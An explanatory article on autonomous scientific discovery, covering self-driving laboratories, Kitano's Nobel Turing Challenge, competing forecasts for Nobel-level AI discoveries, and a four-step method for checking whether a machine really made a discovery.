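# Fully autonomous scientific discovery: the goals, the record and how to score the forecasts

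## How a machine can run an experiment from question to answer

Autonomous scientific discovery is research in which a machine decides which hypothesis to test, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to test next. The field combines artificial intelligence with laboratory robotics. Its most ambitious goal is the AI scientist, a system that would choose a question, form a hypothesis, test it, interpret the result and report it. Universities and companies already run a narrower system, the autonomous or "self-driving" laboratory, in which software chooses physical experiments and robotic equipment performs them.

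Both depend on a closed loop, a cycle in which the result of one experiment determines the next without a person choosing it. In *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab (2025) describe the scientific method as a cycle in which questions lead to hypotheses, hypotheses to experiments, and results to further questions. If a machine only performs the experiments, a person has to complete the cycle. Ross King, whose group built some of the earliest robot scientists, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that laboratory automation becomes a self-driving laboratory only when the feedback loop includes both choosing experiments and interpreting them.

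### One turn of the loop

Paul Jensen, a biomedical engineer at the University of Michigan, wanted to know what the bacteria in the human mouth need to grow. Some of them cause tooth decay and others are beneficial, so an ingredient that feeds only the beneficial ones might one day go into toothpaste. Jensen's group built BacterAI, a program that directs laboratory robots, and used it to study two species of *Streptococcus*.

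People asked which of the 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, each species requires. If every amino acid is either in the mixture or out of it, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible mixtures. The laboratory could run 300 experiments a day when it started in 2020, according to the University of Michigan's *BacterAI*. At that rate, testing every mixture would take more than nine years. A year of refinement raised the rate to 10,000 a day, which would cut the time to about fifteen weeks. But the group also tried mixtures with up to 39 ingredients, which allow about 550 billion combinations, so someone or something has to choose which ones to test.

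BacterAI's hypotheses are predictions about which mixtures the bacteria will grow in. It started with no data on either species. Jensen compares it to a program that learns chess from scratch, making random moves at first and using its wins and losses to learn which moves were good.

The program designs the day's experiments by picking the mixtures whose results it predicts will be most informative. Each mixture is a nutrient broth with certain components left out. A scheduling program then assigns the mixtures to tiny wells in plastic plates, shuffles their positions and adds quality-control samples. Another program, Pourfecto, turns each plate's layout into instructions for particular robots. The group had to write this software itself because automation engineers normally write such instructions by hand.

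The robots then carry out the experiment. The University of Michigan's *Paul Jensen Lab’s ‘Robot Scientist’ Earns U-M Empowering Research with AI Award* describes machines that dispense less than a millionth of a litre at a time and move through hundreds of wells a minute. About every 15 minutes, a robotic arm moves a plate into a measuring device. After 24 hours, the laboratory has a growth curve for every well, which shows both how and how much the bacteria grew.

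Analysis software converts each curve into a signal, and BacterAI compares the signal with its prediction and updates its internal model. The system must also check whether the experiment went as planned. In the Tech Briefs interview *AI can run 10,000 microbial experiments per day*, Jensen named quality control as the larger technical challenge. A scientist looking over a finished experiment can often tell that something went wrong in the set-up, but nobody can look over 10,000 experiments a day.

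The next morning BacterAI issues new predictions and repeats the cycle. Within nine days its predictions were right 90% of the time, and it worked out most of the feeding rules in fewer than 4,000 experiments, according to the University of Michigan's *AI could run a million microbial experiments per year* (2023). Those experiments covered less than 0.4% of the possible mixtures. The announcement does not give the share of mixtures that supported growth, which is needed to judge the accuracy figure. If a species failed to grow in nine mixtures out of ten, a program that always predicted failure would also be right 90% of the time.

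### Automation without autonomy

An automated machine carries out steps that people have specified, while an autonomous one decides what to do next, including which hypothesis to test and how. Jensen's laboratory was highly automated before it was autonomous. Its robots could run thousands of experiments a day, but the scientists could not think up new ones or digest the data at that pace, so the robots stood still most of the time, as Jensen told Tech Briefs. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar arrangement as typical of automated laboratories, with a person setting up the sequence, the system executing it, and a person analysing the results. Jensen's group made its laboratory much more autonomous, with little change to the automation, by keeping the same robots and adding a program that chose the experiments.

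A laboratory can also have autonomy with very little automation. If BacterAI had sent its recipes each morning to a student with a pipette, the laboratory would have been just as autonomous but would have produced far fewer results.

Tobias and Wahab report a classification that keeps the two apart by grading hardware and software separately. The software grade depends on who sets the search space, meaning the variables and the values they may take, and who selects experiments within it. BacterAI selected the experiments, but people had set the space (20 amino acids, each present or absent), chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer. In *Automating the practice of science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) find the same restriction in the pioneering closed-loop systems generally, which all work within a range of designs and models that human researchers have set.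 BacterAI handles only yes-or-no ingredients, so two researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, modified the program before using it to search for the best growth conditions (PNNL, 2026). Jensen's group speaks of building "robot scientists", but by the definitions above BacterAI runs an autonomous laboratory and is not an AI scientist.

Numbered levels of autonomy, which are modeled on the levels for self-driving cars, can blur this. BacterAI seems to belong at level 4 on Tobias and Wahab's five-level scale, since it revises its hypotheses over repeated cycles once people have supplied the goal. On King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, it fits level 3, closed-loop autonomy within a predefined question. A company's claim to have reached "level 4" is therefore hard to interpret unless the company names the scale. The top level is similar on both scales and describes a machine that needs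 no scientific direction beyond, at most, a broad goal. Tobias and Wahab wrote in July 2025 that nobody had reached it, and King wrote in August 2026 that no existing system matched the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. King adds that autonomy doesn't measure the merit of the work, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect results.

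### What language models took over

Large language models, the text-trained programs that became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022, can read papers and propose ingredients that are not on a supplied list, which BacterAI could not do. They search the literature, suggest hypotheses in ordinary language, write code to analyse the data, and draft the report. Researchers call them agents when they can also use software tools and carry a plan through several steps.

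An experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks extended this to a physical laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston to make protein without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the extracted contents of bacteria. People set the goal of making one fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 designed the plates, each with 78 different mixtures in four copies, and a program checked that the robots could physically carry out every design. The robots combined the ingredients and left them to react for about 20 hours. Software then returned the yields to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries, formed new hypotheses and designed the next round.

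GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. It relied on Ginkgo's staff to buy them, and most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale. Staff also prepared and loaded materials, and reformulated some stock solutions when early results varied too much between identical wells.

After six rounds the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best earlier published result of $698. It is hard to say how much of that saving came from GPT-5. Midway through, people improved the DNA template and the preparation of the cell extract, and also gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the earlier record. Performance jumped after these changes, and the experiment had no comparison that would separate their effects. The $422 figure also comes from reactions that the team ran by hand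 in small tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people were needed to improve the protocol and handle the ingredients.

The six rounds took six months. Reaction time explains little of this, because six batches at 20 hours each come to five days if a laboratory can run all the reactions in a batch at once. The rest was presumably spent working through 480 plates, correcting the stocks and buying ingredients, and a better language model would do little to shorten those tasks.

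Experiments that run entirely inside a computer avoid these delays. Musslick and colleagues cite a language-model agent that took machine-learning studies from idea to finished manuscript for an estimated $15 of computing each. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can check a candidate solution with almost no effort and so can generate enormous numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question. They consider the full loop in biomedicine, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still often anecdotal. The survey *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research* similarly reports that most existing agents stop at writing protocols or analysing data, and that human experts largely control the experiments in between.

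Equipment is the other constraint. Automated instruments built for one field transfer poorly to others, and Musslick and colleagues say they often cost millions of dollars. They also break down. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials through the night, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop everything. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how an alert then goes to a sleeping graduate student, who logs in from bed and tries to fix the fault through the laboratory's cameras. According to *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), current designs often assume near-perfect automation. Jensen's group found that more robots meant more time spent on chores, such as fetching supplies from the refrigerator and checking that the machines did not drop plates.

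### Ancestry

Computers automated some of the reasoning in science before they automated experiments. In the 1960s, Joshua Lederberg's team at Stanford wrote DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting the spectra. In the 1980s, the program BACON searched numerical data for equations and rediscovered well-known scientific laws. People supplied the data for these programs, and in 2010 Sparkes and colleagues wrote that most discovery programs still did not design or run their own experiments.

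Chemists meanwhile built automated loops that did hardly any reasoning. Tobias and Wahab point to a 1982 system that adjusted its own solvents to separate compounds better, and to a 1988 robot that varied quantities and reaction times to raise the yield of a reaction. King instead credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues, in 1990, with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly. The two accounts are compatible if a routine that tunes a few settings does not count as AI, and the same dispute over what counts recurs with much newer machines. Interest faded in the 1990s. King's group later combined reasoning with automated experiments in the robot scientists Adam and Eve. Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes from the mid-2000s, and Eve screened compounds for new drugs. King traces AI scientists to Adam and self-driving laboratories to Eve. Autonomous laboratories multiplied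 in chemistry and materials science during the 2010s, and from 2023 researchers began to put language-model agents in charge of them.

### The claims to be judged

Predictions about autonomous discovery come from three sources. One is the research community behind Hiroaki Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. King already calls progress "ahead of schedule", though he is a founder of the field and so not a neutral judge.

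Companies also make promises while raising money. Lila Sciences, an American company, says its goal is "scientific superintelligence", an AI that surpasses people at every step of the scientific method. Nobody can score this promise until the company specifies which people the AI must surpass, on what tasks and by when.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in a talk at Oxford that people and AI working together would achieve a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). The forecast falls due in May 2027 and could come true without any machine having carried out the whole process from question to answer, since people could still choose the question, the experiments or both.

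## What the Nobel Turing Challenge asks for and when people expect it

The Nobel Turing Challenge began as a magazine article, *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (Kitano, 2016). Kitano called on AI researchers to build a system that makes major biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize "and far beyond", but set no deadline. The article mentions 2050 only as the target year for RoboCup, a robot football competition Kitano helped to found. RoboCup aims to produce a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human World Cup winners by then.

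Kitano, a biologist and Sony research executive, started with biomedicine because its researchers could no longer keep up with their own field. They published more than a million papers a year, and the papers left out details that readers had to supply from memory. For example, one yeast study reports that a protein called Msn5 exports a complex from the cell nucleus, but its summary omits where the complex goes. Other papers contradict the majority view, and it is hard to tell which are mistakes and which are the first sign of something new. Kitano compared science in this state to a cottage industry before the industrial revolution.

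Five years later, *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) added a date. It proposed building AI scientists that could do research "autonomously", make discoveries of major importance and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. This version covers all of science and has two goals. The first is an AI scientist that does research "highly autonomously" and makes discoveries at scale. The second is one that chooses strategically what to study and can explain in publications why a discovery matters, how it was reached and what it implies for society.

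BacterAI would count only towards the first goal, because people chose the question it worked on. Kitano is strict even about that goal, describing the robot scientists Adam and Eve as highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail.

### Searching without guessing what matters

Scientists usually pick the hypotheses that seem most likely to lead to important discoveries. Kitano calls this the value-driven approach and proposes an exploration-driven one instead. The machine would generate and test as many hypotheses as it could, regardless of how important they seemed. Kitano expects that a few of the resulting discoveries would be major or lead to major ones.

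The argument for this is what Kitano calls the horizon problem. If the route to a great discovery runs through four or five results that look dull, a researcher who always follows the most promising lead will turn back before the end, while a machine that tests everything will get there. Kitano illustrates this with a diagram of an imaginary landscape, and uses real discoveries to show something else, that science is largely search and optimization. One of them is the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film. Shirakawa noticed it and refined the process, then worked with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger to make the material conduct, and the three shared a Nobel Prize. Kitano treats the intern's mistake as a random step that took the search outside its normal range.

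His other example, Shinya Yamanaka's discovery of four factors that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells, is closer to the value-driven approach. Yamanaka had a well-defined goal of obvious medical value and searched for a way to reach it. Both examples are successes, so we can't tell from them how many dull results never lead to anything important, and the case for exhaustive search depends on that number.

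A machine working this way needs some order in which to test things. Kitano arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each one depends on others about smaller mechanisms. In his example, a hypothesis h1 about a biological process holds if h2 explains it, or if h3 and h4 explain it together:

h1 ← h2 or (h3 and h4)

The next level down contains hypotheses about molecules, with h5 and h6 under h2, h6 and h7 under h3, and h8 under h4. The machine tests the molecular hypotheses first and works upwards. One experiment on h6 helps test both h2 and h3 as explanations of h1, which saves work. In the full version, every node is a whole set of hypotheses, and the system works out which sets it must verify first and which data it needs from databases or new experiments. Kitano admits that some processes can't be broken down this way. Where the behaviour of an entire network of molecules matters, such as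 a sudden switch from one state to another, the machine would have to reconstruct the network and connect it to a mathematical concept, which is harder.

In 2016 Kitano responded to the objection that brute force is too inefficient and that the skill in science lies in asking the right question. He argued that the right question matters mainly because careers are short and budgets limited, and that with enough time and resources, pursuing the wrong questions does no harm. He also pointed to the history of AI. Early researchers widely believed that brute force would fail at chess and that programs would need clever rules of thumb, but programs succeeded through computing power, memory and learning. The 2021 paper repeats this argument and adds the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by starting with random moves, without studying human games, and became stronger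 than the version that had studied them.

Kitano concedes three differences between science and board games:

1. Go has roughly 10^170 possible positions, which is an enormous number but a finite one. The space of scientific hypotheses is open-ended and possibly infinite.
2. A program can describe a position on a board exactly. Scientific papers and data are often vague, incomplete or wrong.
3. Testing a hypothesis usually takes an experiment, which costs far more time and money than evaluating a move.

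Kitano thinks all three are manageable. The machine could begin with a single kind of hypothesis, about molecular mechanisms. It could handle unreliable papers by keeping several conflicting versions of what is known, splitting a version when new data contradict it and merging or dropping versions when later data resolve the conflict. On the cost of experiments, he cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that robots already on the market could automate 86–89% of the protocols.

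These measures help, but they don't make an exhaustive search possible. Jensen's laboratory in Michigan can run 10,000 experiments a day. At that rate, testing all 550 billion mixtures of 39 ingredients would take about 150,000 years and answer only one narrow question about one species of bacterium. BacterAI instead chose the experiments it would learn most from. So did a robotic system that Kitano cites as a success, which found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million combinations. It used Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that picks each trial based on the results of earlier ones. AlphaGo Zero also examined only a tiny fraction of the positions in Go.

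Kitano accepts that an AI scientist "is not free from resource limitation", and he names the sampling of hypotheses as one of the most important research problems. His proposal therefore reduces to choosing experiments by how much could be learned from them, not by how important the answer looks. That is still a departure from how most laboratories work. But a Go program can learn from whether it won, which the rules determine, while Kitano writes that no rigid method exists for estimating the significance of a discovery. A machine that tested a million hypotheses would still have to recognise the one that mattered. OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, an essay on the same challenge, includes noticing a significant discovery among the abilities that AI systems would need to acquire.

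### What would count as success

The stated mission is for a machine to win a Nobel Prize by 2050, but Kitano calls the prize a "symbolic target" that illustrates the level of discovery he has in mind. He writes that the value lies in machines that make discoveries continuously, and that a single discovery would not be sufficient. He also rules out the most extreme interpretation, in which machines make all major discoveries.

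Kitano would consider the challenge "practically achieved" when someone has to alert the Nobel committee to possible confusion about potential recipients. He imagines a developer giving an AI scientist an invented identity, complete with a researcher's registration number. His model is Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, who published a decisive contribution online and whose real identity is unknown. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell that the scientist was a machine. OIST's *When robots become researchers*, an interview with Kitano at his institute in Okinawa, describes the aim as winning the prize without the judges realising that the winner isn't human.

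The Nobel Turing Challenge builds on the Feigenbaum test, a variation on the Turing test that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed in 2003. An expert in some field puts problems to an eminent colleague and to a machine, without knowing which is which, and asks both for explanations and theories. The machine passes if the expert cannot identify it more often than chance. Passing would show that the machine has an expert's command of the subject, but not that it had discovered anything, since good answers about existing science would be enough to pass.

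The test also fits badly with the method, because Kitano wants "an alternative form of science" unlike the human kind. He leaves open whether an AI scientist would be indistinguishable from a person. A committee would soon become suspicious of a supposed researcher who published thousands of minor findings a year.

The required degree of autonomy is also loosely defined. The mission statement uses the word "autonomously" and the first goal uses "highly autonomously". Later in the paper, Kitano doubts that complete autonomy is achievable, because the owner's intentions will always influence the system. He allows human experts to serve as components of an AI scientist. He expects people to keep the intellectual property because they decide to run the machine and answer for the results. He doesn't specify how much human help is too much.

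These passages allow at least four readings of "achieved":

| Reading | Basis in the 2021 paper | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The prize itself | The mission statement | A machine wins a Nobel Prize by 2050 |
| Nobel-level quality | The prize as a symbol | Experts judge that a largely autonomous system made a discovery of that rank |
| A continuing engine | The two goals, and the remark that one discovery is not enough | A system chooses its own topics, explains its results and makes major discoveries repeatedly |
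| Mistaken identity | The completion test | Someone warns the Nobel committee that a candidate may be a machine |

The same event can satisfy some of these readings and not others. Suppose a company announces that its AI system has found the cause of Alzheimer's disease, and other laboratories confirm it. That could satisfy the second reading immediately. It would not satisfy the third until the system had done something comparable again, and it would never satisfy the fourth, because everyone would know that an AI system had made the discovery. Conversely, a person could do brilliant work, publish it under an invented name and start a rumour that the author was a machine. That would put the committee on alert even though no machine had discovered anything.

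King, who helped to start the challenge, removed some of this trouble when he restated the target in August 2026. He asks for AI scientists that, by 2050, make major discoveries "highly autonomously", at or above the level of the best human scientists and including some of Nobel quality. The discoveries must survive experiment, replication or proof, but the AI scientists no longer have to imitate a human scientist's conversation. He would judge success by seven criteria: genuine novelty, a causal contribution by the machine, documented autonomy, compelling evidence, independent verification, faithful communication and repeatability across problems. This is a much better standard than an alert to a committee, because every criterion can be judged on evidence. But the criteria have no thresholds, so two judges could agree on all the facts about a discovery and still disagree about whether the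 machine was autonomous enough or had succeeded on enough problems.

### The workshops

According to King, the challenge became an organised effort at a workshop in London in February 2020. That month, Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, devoted her presidential address at a large AI conference in New York to whether an AI could write scientific papers and possibly win a Nobel Prize (Blumenthal and Dawson, 2020, *USC at AAAI-20 Conference*). Kitano thanks both King and Gil in his 2021 paper for helping to start the challenge.

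A second large meeting took place at Rånäs Castle near Stockholm from 3 to 6 October 2023. Its programme notes, published by WASP (2024), a Swedish research programme, discuss the open problems more frankly than the papers do, including whether the challenge requires artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) and what would make good intermediate goals. The notes also propose an annual prize for AI systems only. Under that proposal, the challenge "will be met" when the AI prize goes to research that people recognise as equal to or better than Nobel-winning research. This adds a fifth reading to the four above. WASP lists Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel chemistry committee, on the organising committee, so the group had expert advice on what the Nobel Prize rewards.

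The AI prize was still only an idea in October 2025, when the agenda of the challenge's meetings included how to fund it, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of an article from the journal Nature. Kitano's article offers no prize, although Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) describes the challenge as a competition set up in 2016 to offer one.

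The Rånäs meeting also led to a short public statement, *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, in which King, Kitano and colleagues express the belief that achievements worthy of a Nobel Prize "can be fully automated" and that this is "achievable by the year 2050". "Fully" goes beyond the "highly autonomously" in the background note on the same page, and beyond what Kitano had thought possible two years earlier. But "achievable" is weaker than a forecast, because someone can believe that a goal is achievable by 2050 and still expect it not to be achieved by then.

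Later meetings were more practical. At a workshop in Tokyo in February 2024, King counted around a hundred robot scientists worldwide, according to his abstract in OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*. He said that most of them optimise a product instead of improving a scientific theory, and that most have not conclusively shown that they save time or money compared with human researchers. The first limitation matters more here, because improving the yield of a known product is far from either of Kitano's goals.

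In March 2025 researchers from India and Japan met in Tokyo under the challenge's name. Most of the programme in The Systems Biology Institute's *Bridging Excellence in AI Science* covers tools for human scientists, such as software that extracts information from papers or finds better conditions for growing cells. One talk was titled "Researchers Break Ground, AI Is Just the Shovel". An April 2026 paper on the lessons of the meeting called for joint funding and pilot "AI Scientist" laboratories, according to Academic Jobs' *Indo-Japan AI for Science*. Such meetings and papers are evidence that the challenge has kept a community together for six years, but they don't measure that community's progress.

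### Dates and reasons

Participants in the 2020 London workshop made the most detailed forecast, which the OECD reports using another scale of automation, from zero to five. At Level Two a machine fully automates one important part of the research cycle. At Level Three it selects models within a range of hypotheses that people supply, at Level Four it generates and explores the hypotheses itself, and at Level Five it needs no human input. The participants expected Levels Two and Three to be widespread within five years (2025, counting from the workshop), Level Four within 10 to 15 years (2030 to 2035) and Level Five within 20 to 30 years (2040 to 2050).

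Only the first of these dates has passed. The essay places machine learning at Level Two, and the Rånäs notes already reported more than 128,000 references to it in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. That part of the forecast looks right. Level Three is harder to judge, because nobody defined "widespread". The levels are also open to dispute. The essay puts robot scientists at Level Four, where people do almost nothing except supply consumables, while Kitano denies that Adam and Eve were autonomous at all.

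In an October 2025 Nature article, which Scientific American reprinted, King said it was "almost certain" that AI would become capable of Nobel-winning work. He added, "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10." That gives a range of 2035 to 2075, which ends 25 years after the deadline of the challenge he helps to organise.

King's confidence comes largely from chess. Chess programs started out weak and improved through every level of human ability until they beat the world champion, without becoming intelligent in any other way. King argues that scientific ability is also a continuum, from routine work to the rare capacity to transform a field, and that AI scientists will move along it too. If so, progress on routine problems is progress towards a Nobel-level discovery. The notes for Rånäs raise the main doubt about this. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, which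 solves puzzles within an accepted framework, from the revolutions that replace the framework. If Nobel-level work is revolutionary in this sense, a machine could become extremely good at puzzles and never produce any. But Kitano's own examples suggest that much prize-winning work is fairly ordinary search and optimization, and if that is typical, King's analogy could hold even if machines never produce a revolution.

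Sam Rodriques, the chief executive of the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, expects it much sooner. He told Nature that AI in science would come in three waves, according to the reprint in Scientific American. In the first, AI assists with particular tasks. In the second, it develops and evaluates its own hypotheses by searching the literature and analysing data. In the third, it asks its own questions, then designs and performs its own experiments without needing a person. Rodriques considers the third wave inevitable and, according to the article, thinks AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". He thinks the most likely areas are materials science and diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, because they combine large open problems with an unmet need.

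The forecast has a near date, which makes it more useful than King's, but it combines a possibility ("could") with a deadline ("at the latest"). If 2030 ends without such a discovery, a defender can still say that it could have happened. It is also unclear whether the discovery must come from a third-wave system or whether one from an AI assistant would count. Rodriques was talking about a discovery, so the years that usually pass before a Nobel Prize is awarded do not count against him. He leads an organisation whose stated aim is to build the third wave, which gives him close knowledge of the technology and a reason to be optimistic about it.

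Gil's forecast for Nobel-worthy discoveries by AI depends on what researchers do next. In *Will AI Write Scientific Papers in the Future?* (Gil, 2022), the published version of her address, she was hopeful that AI would write papers and thought it might happen sooner than people expected. By October 2025 she was arguing that a Nobel-worthy AI scientist would need a wider range of tools than language models, above all meta-reasoning, the ability to evaluate and adjust one's own reasoning. Such a system could judge which experiments would be most informative and revise its theories when the results came in. She thought a government programme putting a billion dollars into fundamental research would speed up progress a great deal, but she expected Nobel-worthy discoveries to stay distant if language models remained the focus. Gil gave no date, but a language-model system that produced such a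 discovery soon, without a new method of reasoning, would count against her view.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agrees that AI can accelerate science. But the idea of a machine making a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists sounds to him like hype, the Nature article in Scientific American reports. He argues that AI systems will struggle to pose fresh questions because they know the world only through the data that people feed them, whereas human researchers draw on lived experience when they work out basic principles. The article cites two experiments in support. In one, a model learned to predict how a planet orbits a star but did not recover the physical laws behind the orbit. In the other, a model learned to find its way around New York City but could not produce an accurate map of the streets.

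Those experiments show that accurate prediction does not guarantee understanding, but a system with its own laboratory might not fail in the same way, since it could test its ideas and be proved wrong. The objection is also weaker in mathematics, where a proof requires no experience of the physical world. It applies mainly to the Stockholm Declaration's version of the goal, which calls for full automation. Kitano's 2021 version lets people choose the broad aims and even work inside the system, and Kambhampati could accept much of that.

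The forecasts moved little in 2026. When King restated the target in August, he kept the date of 2050 but revised the definition of success. Clark's forecast for May 2027 is the boldest on timing, but it concerns people and AI working together. Kitano had described much the same partnership in 2016. He expected AI systems and human researchers to make major discoveries together, just as people and computers already played as teams in one form of chess.

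## How to check a claim that a machine made a discovery

A reader can check most claims of machine discovery in four steps. The first is to write down who did each part of the work. The second is to find out how much help the system needed and how many attempts it made. The third is to look for the result in earlier literature, and the fourth is to see whether anyone outside the project has repeated or relied on it. The reader has to judge the discovery's importance separately.

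### Who did each stage

For each of seven stages, enter "people", "machine", "both" or "not stated", with a note of what people supplied.

| Stage | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Who picked the topic and set limits on the possible answers? |
| Hypothesis | Who proposed the answer that the project tested? |
| Design | Who chose the materials, measurements and comparisons? |
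| Physical execution | Who handled the samples and kept the equipment running? |
| Analysis | Who decided what the data meant and which data to discard? |
| Next step | Who decided what to do after each result, and when to stop? |
| Writing up | Who chose which results to report, and who drafted the report? |

"Not stated" comes up often, partly because scientists describe their methods in the passive voice. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. It says the compounds for testing were "selected based on synthetic accessibility, novelty and medicinal chemistry properties", but not whether a chemist or a program selected them. Zitnik proposes that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis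 that produced it, which would settle many such cases. Scientists would still choose which experiments to pursue under that proposal, so the entry for "next step" would be "both" at most.

Published scales of autonomy compress the seven entries into one or two grades, and lose different things in doing so.

| Scale | What it grades | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tobias and Wahab | Hardware and software separately | Who wrote up the work and chose which results to report |
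| King, 0 to 5 | The system as a whole | Which stages people did, since two systems at the same level can differ |
| London workshop, 0 to 5 | How much of the research cycle runs without people | The knowledge that people built in beforehand |
| Kitano | A path from AI as a tool, through automation, to autonomy | The point at which an automated system becomes autonomous |

*Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the seven-stage record because it links levels of autonomy to stages of research. A grid of levels and stages can show that a system is autonomous in analysis but not in choosing questions. But because a level describes a type of system, it can't show how often staff rescued the system during a particular project, or how many other projects failed.

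### How much help, and how many attempts

Two numbers supply what the levels lack, and most announcements omit both:

- interventions per completed experiment = unplanned human actions ÷ experiments completed
- attempts per reported success = all runs started ÷ successes reported

Suppose two laboratories each complete 400 experiments in a month. Staff step in 8 times at one laboratory (0.02 times per experiment) and 600 times at the other (1.5 times per experiment), yet both can truthfully announce that an AI system ran 400 experiments.

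It helps to count human repairs separately from human scientific decisions. A technician who clears a jammed rack leaves the scientific choices to the machine, but a scientist who rejects its hypothesis or improves its ingredients is making some of those choices. OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiment involved both kinds of intervention. Funders can ask for both counts, and the British agency ARIA has a rule on reporting human help.

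The number of attempts matters because a company can run a system many times and announce only the best result. Suppose an AI scientist produces a sound finding in 2% of its runs. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one sound finding is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Someone who saw only the announcement couldn't distinguish this system from one that succeeds every time.

Selecting the best result also exaggerates its size. Suppose a robot makes 100 alloys, all with a true strength of 100 units, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The highest reading will average about 125. With 1,000 alloys it will average about 132, even though none of the alloys is stronger. If the laboratory measures the winning alloy again, the new reading will average 100, so a reader checking the claim needs that second measurement.

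False findings can accumulate when a system tests many hypotheses and few of them are true. Suppose a system tests 200 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Its test detects 8 of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the 190 false ones, which is 9 or 10. More than half of its "confirmed" hypotheses are then false, even though the test rejects 95% of false hypotheses.

If people looked through the results and picked the winner, that also belongs in the seven-stage record, because they did part of the analysis.

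### Whether the result was already known

A system can show only that a result is missing from the sources it searched, so the reader should look for the result under every name it might have. For example, the gene database KEGG's *Saccharomyces cerevisiae (budding yeast): YGL202W* lists a yeast enzyme as a 2-aminoadipate transaminase, while Bulfer (2013) calls the same activity α-aminoadipate aminotransferase, so a search for one name can miss papers that use the other.

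Novelty also comes in degrees. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK, which Insilico Medicine (2026) describes as a novel target. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research connecting TNIK to five signalling pathways that drive fibrosis, or scarring, and compare their molecule with two older TNIK inhibitors. They say that nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), the lung disease in question. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* calls it "a well-characterized target". Both descriptions are fair, because researchers already knew the protein but its proposed use against IPF was new. The software also ranked the targets with a novelty filter switched on, so the target's novelty partly reflects that setting.

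A trained model may also have had the answer in its training data. Ren and colleagues describe a useful precaution they call a time machine approach. They trained their target-finding models on data published before a certain date and checked whether the models could predict the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This prevents the models from repeating an answer from their training data, but it measures how well they predict which targets will interest the industry, and many of those targets never yield a drug.

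### The ladder of evidence

The last step is to find the highest rung that the result has reached:

1. **Announcement.** The developer says that the system made a discovery.
2. **Released data.** Outsiders can inspect the measurements, including those from failed attempts.
3. **Peer review.** Specialists have examined the paper, usually without repeating the experiments.
4. **Independent replication.** A group with no stake in the result has obtained it again.
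5. **Use.** Other people rely on the result, for instance by prescribing an approved drug.

Results don't always reach the rungs in order, and people sometimes use a finding that nobody has replicated. In medicine the upper rungs take years, as the history of rentosertib shows. The later dates are Insilico's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

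| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| About 18 months later | It nominates a molecule for development |
| March 2024 | A peer-reviewed paper describes the discovery and a safety trial in 78 healthy people |
| 2025 | A peer-reviewed paper reports a Phase 2a trial in 71 patients |
| September 2026 | The first patient in the Phase 3 trial receives a dose |
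| November 2028 | Last patient enrolled (planned) |
| December 2029 | First Phase 3 results (planned) |
| September 2030 | Approval (planned) |

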